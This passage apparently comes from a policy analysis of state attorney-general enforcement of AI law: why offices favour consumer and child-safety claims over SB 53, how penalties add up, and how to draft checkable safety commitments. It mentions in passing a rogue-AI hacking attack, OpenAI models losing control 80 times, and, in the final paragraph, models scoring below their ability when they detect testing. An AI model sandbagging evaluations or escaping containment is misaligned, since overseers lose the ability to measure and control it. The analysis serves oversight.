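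A lack of technical staff could still explain why the office hasn't acted. OpenAI's defense depends partly on how autonomous the model was, which a lawyer can't judge alone. The office may also be investigating in private. The California Attorney General said in September that the office was monitoring compliance with California law across the industry while it investigated the Hugging Face attack. In that case, too, the office sued under consumer and nuisance law.

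### Other explanations for the pattern

**Voters care more about children.** Most attorneys general are elected, and harm to a child is easier to explain to voters than a missing safeguards report. Connecticut's attorney general, William Tong, told Reuters that harm from AI and social media was "the consumer protection fight of our time". Oregon's attorney general, Dan Rayfield, told OPB that no specific incident in the state had led to the lawsuit, which suggests that general public concern was enough.

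This explanation fits the child-safety cases but not the restructuring agreement or the Hugging Face lawsuit. It is also compatible with the capacity hypothesis, because the most popular cases happen to be among the easiest to investigate.

**Older laws have settled precedents.** Lawyers know how courts read consumer protection law, and they have recently used it successfully against technology companies. Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, reports that the October lawsuits came after Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) describes the approach as a "playbook" that had already won $942 million from Meta. An office can adapt an earlier complaint much faster than it can write the first one under a new law.

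Despite that success, not every state has taken part. Forty-two attorneys general participated in the 2023 litigation against Meta, while eight, seven of them Republicans, participated in the October action against OpenAI. Some offices may be waiting to see how the first cases go.

**SB 53 is new and narrow.** By December 2026 the law had been in force for less than a year, and a complicated investigation can easily take longer. Legislators had also narrowed it before it passed. Among other changes, they raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million, according to a California Assembly analysis. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, which made the GPT-5.3-Codex allegation, told Nolan that the law required little more than adopting a voluntary safety plan and being honest about it.

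The Hugging Face attack probably fell outside SB 53's duty to report incidents. Governor Gavin Newsom had earlier vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, thinks the narrower approach was a mistake, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). SB 53's limits explain the choice of consumer law for the Hugging Face attack at least as well as a lack of technical staff does. They don't explain the silence over GPT-5.3-Codex, because the law's duty to follow a framework applied to that release.

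**Federal officials may override state AI laws.** In July 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ban on enforcing state AI laws. That December, President Trump issued an executive order threatening states with the loss of broadband funding that Congress had approved, according to GovTech's *New York’s New AI Law Creates Oversight Office, Standards*. An executive order alone cannot cancel a state law, but Congress or a court can. A comprehensive AI bill supported by OpenAI and Anthropic was still before Congress in November 2026, according to Barmann. Its effect on state laws would depend on the final wording.

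AI companies can challenge new laws as well. xAI sued to block AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. According to Sokhansanj, the company argued that the law took its trade secrets and compelled its speech, although OpenAI and Anthropic had already published their summaries. A judge refused to suspend the law, and Bonta defended that decision on appeal in July 2026 (MLex, *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court*, 2026). Simpson's *xAI v. Bonta* notes that xAI had also sued Colorado's attorney general in April over that state's AI Act.

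An office could lose a year's work if a court struck down the law behind its case. Consumer law is a safer basis because it is old and applies to every business. Child-safety cases are safer still, since the December order directed officials to leave state child-safety laws out of the federal override they were drafting. But an office that already has the evidence can add an SB 53 claim to a consumer lawsuit with little extra work, and would still have the consumer claim if the SB 53 claim failed. The main drawback is that the extra claim might prompt a constitutional challenge and delay the whole case.

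### What evidence would separate these explanations

Several explanations can be true at once. The table gives the pattern to look for if one of them matters most.

| Main reason | What offices should do |
|---|---|
| Lack of technical capacity | Take more cases that require model testing after they hire technologists, whatever the subject |
| Voters' concern for children | Take difficult child-safety cases and pass over easy cases about other harms |
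| Settled precedents | Bring technically difficult claims, but only under older laws |
| SB 53's newness and narrow scope | Bring SB 53 cases after a first court ruling or a broader amendment, without new staff |
| Risk of a federal override | Bring SB 53 cases once Congress or the courts confirm that the law is safe |

The best test would compare the same offices before and after they hired technical staff. States have hired at different times, which helps, but each brings so few AI cases that one lawsuit could change the result. An office may also hire a technologist because it already plans to take on technical cases, in which case the hiring would not be the cause of those cases.

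Records of the cases offices turned down would be more informative. Suppose California received ten complaints about missing documents and ten about badly designed tests, and investigated eight of the first group but only one of the second. That would be good evidence for the capacity hypothesis, especially if staff had written that they couldn't assess the tests. The annual report on whistleblower disclosures, due from 2027, might include some of this information, although the law does not require the office to say why it closed a complaint.

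On the evidence so far, attorney general offices probably focused on children's safety because the public was concerned about it and the relevant law was familiar. Their limited capacity better explains why nearly every case began with evidence that others had gathered.

### What a violation is worth

A single violation of SB 53 is worth at most $1 million, a figure that McGuireWoods (2025), a law firm, also gives. The maximum under California's Unfair Competition Law is $2,500, which is what the state is seeking for each violation in its lawsuit against OpenAI. It takes 400 consumer violations to reach the same total:

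$1,000,000 ÷ $2,500 = 400

A popular product can pass that number in minutes if a judge counts each person who saw a misleading claim. The table compares possible penalties with the $2.204 million that California's attorney general requested for a year of SB 53 enforcement.

| Case | Violations | Penalty for each | Total | Years of the SB 53 team's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One SB 53 violation at the maximum | 1 | $1 million | $1 million | 0.45 |
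| Ten SB 53 violations at the maximum | 10 | $1 million | $10 million | 4.5 |
| Misleading claim seen by 10,000 people | 10,000 | $2,500 | $25 million | 11 |
| Misleading claim seen by 1 million people, at the maximum | 1 million | $2,500 | $2.5 billion | 1,134 |
| The same claim with a much smaller penalty | 1 million | $10 | $10 million | 4.5 |
| Pelvic mesh trial | 275,195 | $1,250 | $344 million | 156 |

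To cover the team's cost, the office would have to win the maximum penalty for three SB 53 violations a year, or for 882 violations of consumer law.

Suppose an office has to choose between two cases. Each would take half the SB 53 team a year, cost $1.1 million, and have an even chance of success. One alleges a single SB 53 violation, so the expected penalty is at most $500,000. The other concerns a misleading claim that 100,000 people saw. Even if the judge allowed only $100 per person, the expected penalty would be $5 million.

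Consumer penalties in California go partly into a fund for further consumer cases, which gives the attorney general a financial incentive to pursue them. Money is not the only reason attorneys general choose cases, though, and a court order can matter more than a penalty. The state can reduce the difference by using an SB 53 breach as the basis for an Unfair Competition claim. SB 53 doesn't define what counts as one violation, so a court might count a company's ignoring its framework for 30 days as one violation or as 30.

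Judges rarely award totals like $2.5 billion. Under California law, they consider how serious, persistent and deliberate the conduct was, along with the defendant's assets. They also decide how to count violations. For a web page, a judge could count each person who saw it, each day it was online, or the whole page as a single violation. In the mesh case, the trial judge counted many violations but set each penalty at $1,250, which halved the possible total of $688 million.

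The state and federal constitutions also forbid excessive fines. In a 2005 tobacco case, the California Supreme Court compared the penalty with the company's degree of fault, the harm, the penalties in similar laws and the company's ability to pay. Under that test, a court might find a very large penalty excessive if few people relied on the statement. Since most large cases settle, both sides usually discount the maximum penalty for the risk of losing.

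Oregon's $2.035 billion claim equals exactly 81,400 penalties of $25,000, the most that Oregon's law allows for a willful violation, although OPB describes the sum as damages. The state would have to justify both the number of violations and the amount for each.

Legislators can write penalties that grow with the number of people affected. The April 2026 version of SB 1119, a California bill on chatbots and children, would allow penalties of up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026). A negligent violation affecting 200 children could therefore bring a $1 million penalty, equal to the largest single penalty under SB 53. The same method would work badly for catastrophic risk, where the law is meant to be enforced before there are any victims to count.

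### Writing commitments that an office can enforce

Whoever drafts a law, settlement or safety framework can make it much easier to enforce. The table shows four typical promises rewritten so that a lawyer could check them.

| Loose promise | Version an office can enforce | What a lawyer checks |
|---|---|---|
| "We test our models thoroughly before release" | The company finishes the listed tests and signs a dated report at least 14 days before release | Two dates and a list of tests |
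| "Our leadership reviews serious risks" | The head of safety approves or rejects each release in writing, with reasons | The signed decision and the signer's testimony |
| "We keep appropriate records" | The company keeps test logs, monitoring alerts and a working copy of the model for five years | Whether the files exist and open |
| "We may consult outside experts" | The company pays for an expert of the state's choice before it releases a model in its highest risk tiers | The contract, the invoice and the full report |

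A dated report prevents a company from putting together its reasons for a release after something has gone wrong. It should also include the results that counted against the release, since a report can be on time and still omit a failed test.

A named officer gives investigators someone to question. Without one, each manager may say that another team made the decision. The company should have to name someone with the power to stop a release. Otherwise, it might choose a junior employee who only signs the form.

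*Preserved records* matter most for testing inside the company, which outsiders cannot observe. The commitment should list the records the company must keep, because a company could reasonably delete millions of routine logs to save money. It could also set a deadline for giving those records to the state after an incident. California's investigators might then have received the logs from OpenAI's 80 losses of control without arguing over each request.

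OpenAI's 2025 memorandum covers expert help with some corporate changes but not with model releases. Company-paid experts would fill that gap. If a company released six high-risk models a year and an expert spent 200 hours on each, the work would cost $600,000 to $1.2 million at rates of $500 to $1,000 an hour. That is between a quarter and slightly more than half of the SB 53 team's annual budget. The state should choose the expert and receive the report first, because otherwise the company could influence both.

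Outside audits still create work for the attorney general's office. Under SB 1119, companies would have to submit child-safety audits. The attorney general would write independence rules for the auditors and publish a summary of every report. The California Senate Appropriations Committee expected this annual reporting to bring "major costs". Another California bill, the Assure Act, would place third-party safety auditors inside major AI companies and extend the state's rules to model development (Washenko, 2026, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*). Its drafters will also face the question of who in the state government reads the findings.

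Small choices of wording also affect how much work enforcement takes. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training or evaluation and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents. It proposed defining these incidents as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and expose confidential information (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The word "could" covers near misses, which are valuable warnings, but an engineer would have to judge each one. If the definition covered only models that *did* get past the controls, a lawyer could apply it from the logs, but the state would hear about fewer dangers. A law could combine the two by penalizing developers that fail to report actual breaches and requiring a simple quarterly list of near misses.

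### Promises that are easy to check may miss the main danger

One objection to this kind of drafting is that it rewards paperwork. A framework might contain 20 commitments, of which 18 concern dates, signatures and documents, while the other two require the company to contain its agents and to stop work on a model it cannot control. The company could keep the first 18, break the other two and truthfully report 90 percent compliance. Its managers might also move people from difficult safety research to report writing, because an attorney general is more likely to notice a late report than a weak experiment.

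Good records help with the harder questions. OpenAI's staff saw a warning on 27 June 2026 and let the test continue. With a dated note of who made that decision and why, the state can ask whether it was reasonable, rather than first having to reconstruct it from memory and scattered messages. However, records mostly help after the event, when a lawsuit can do little about a catastrophe.

A better commitment requires steps that are easy to check when a model shows a dangerous capability. For example, a company might promise to stop work on any model that passes a named hacking test until an outside expert confirms in writing that specific containment measures are in place. A lawyer can check whether the model passed, whether work stopped and whether the expert signed. The company pays the expert to make the technical judgment.

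Even this depends on the test. Models improve quickly, a company may choose a test that its next model is likely to fail, and a model may score below its actual ability when it detects that it is being tested. The expert would therefore need the power to replace the test, and the attorney general's office would need at least one person who could tell when the expert was wrong.
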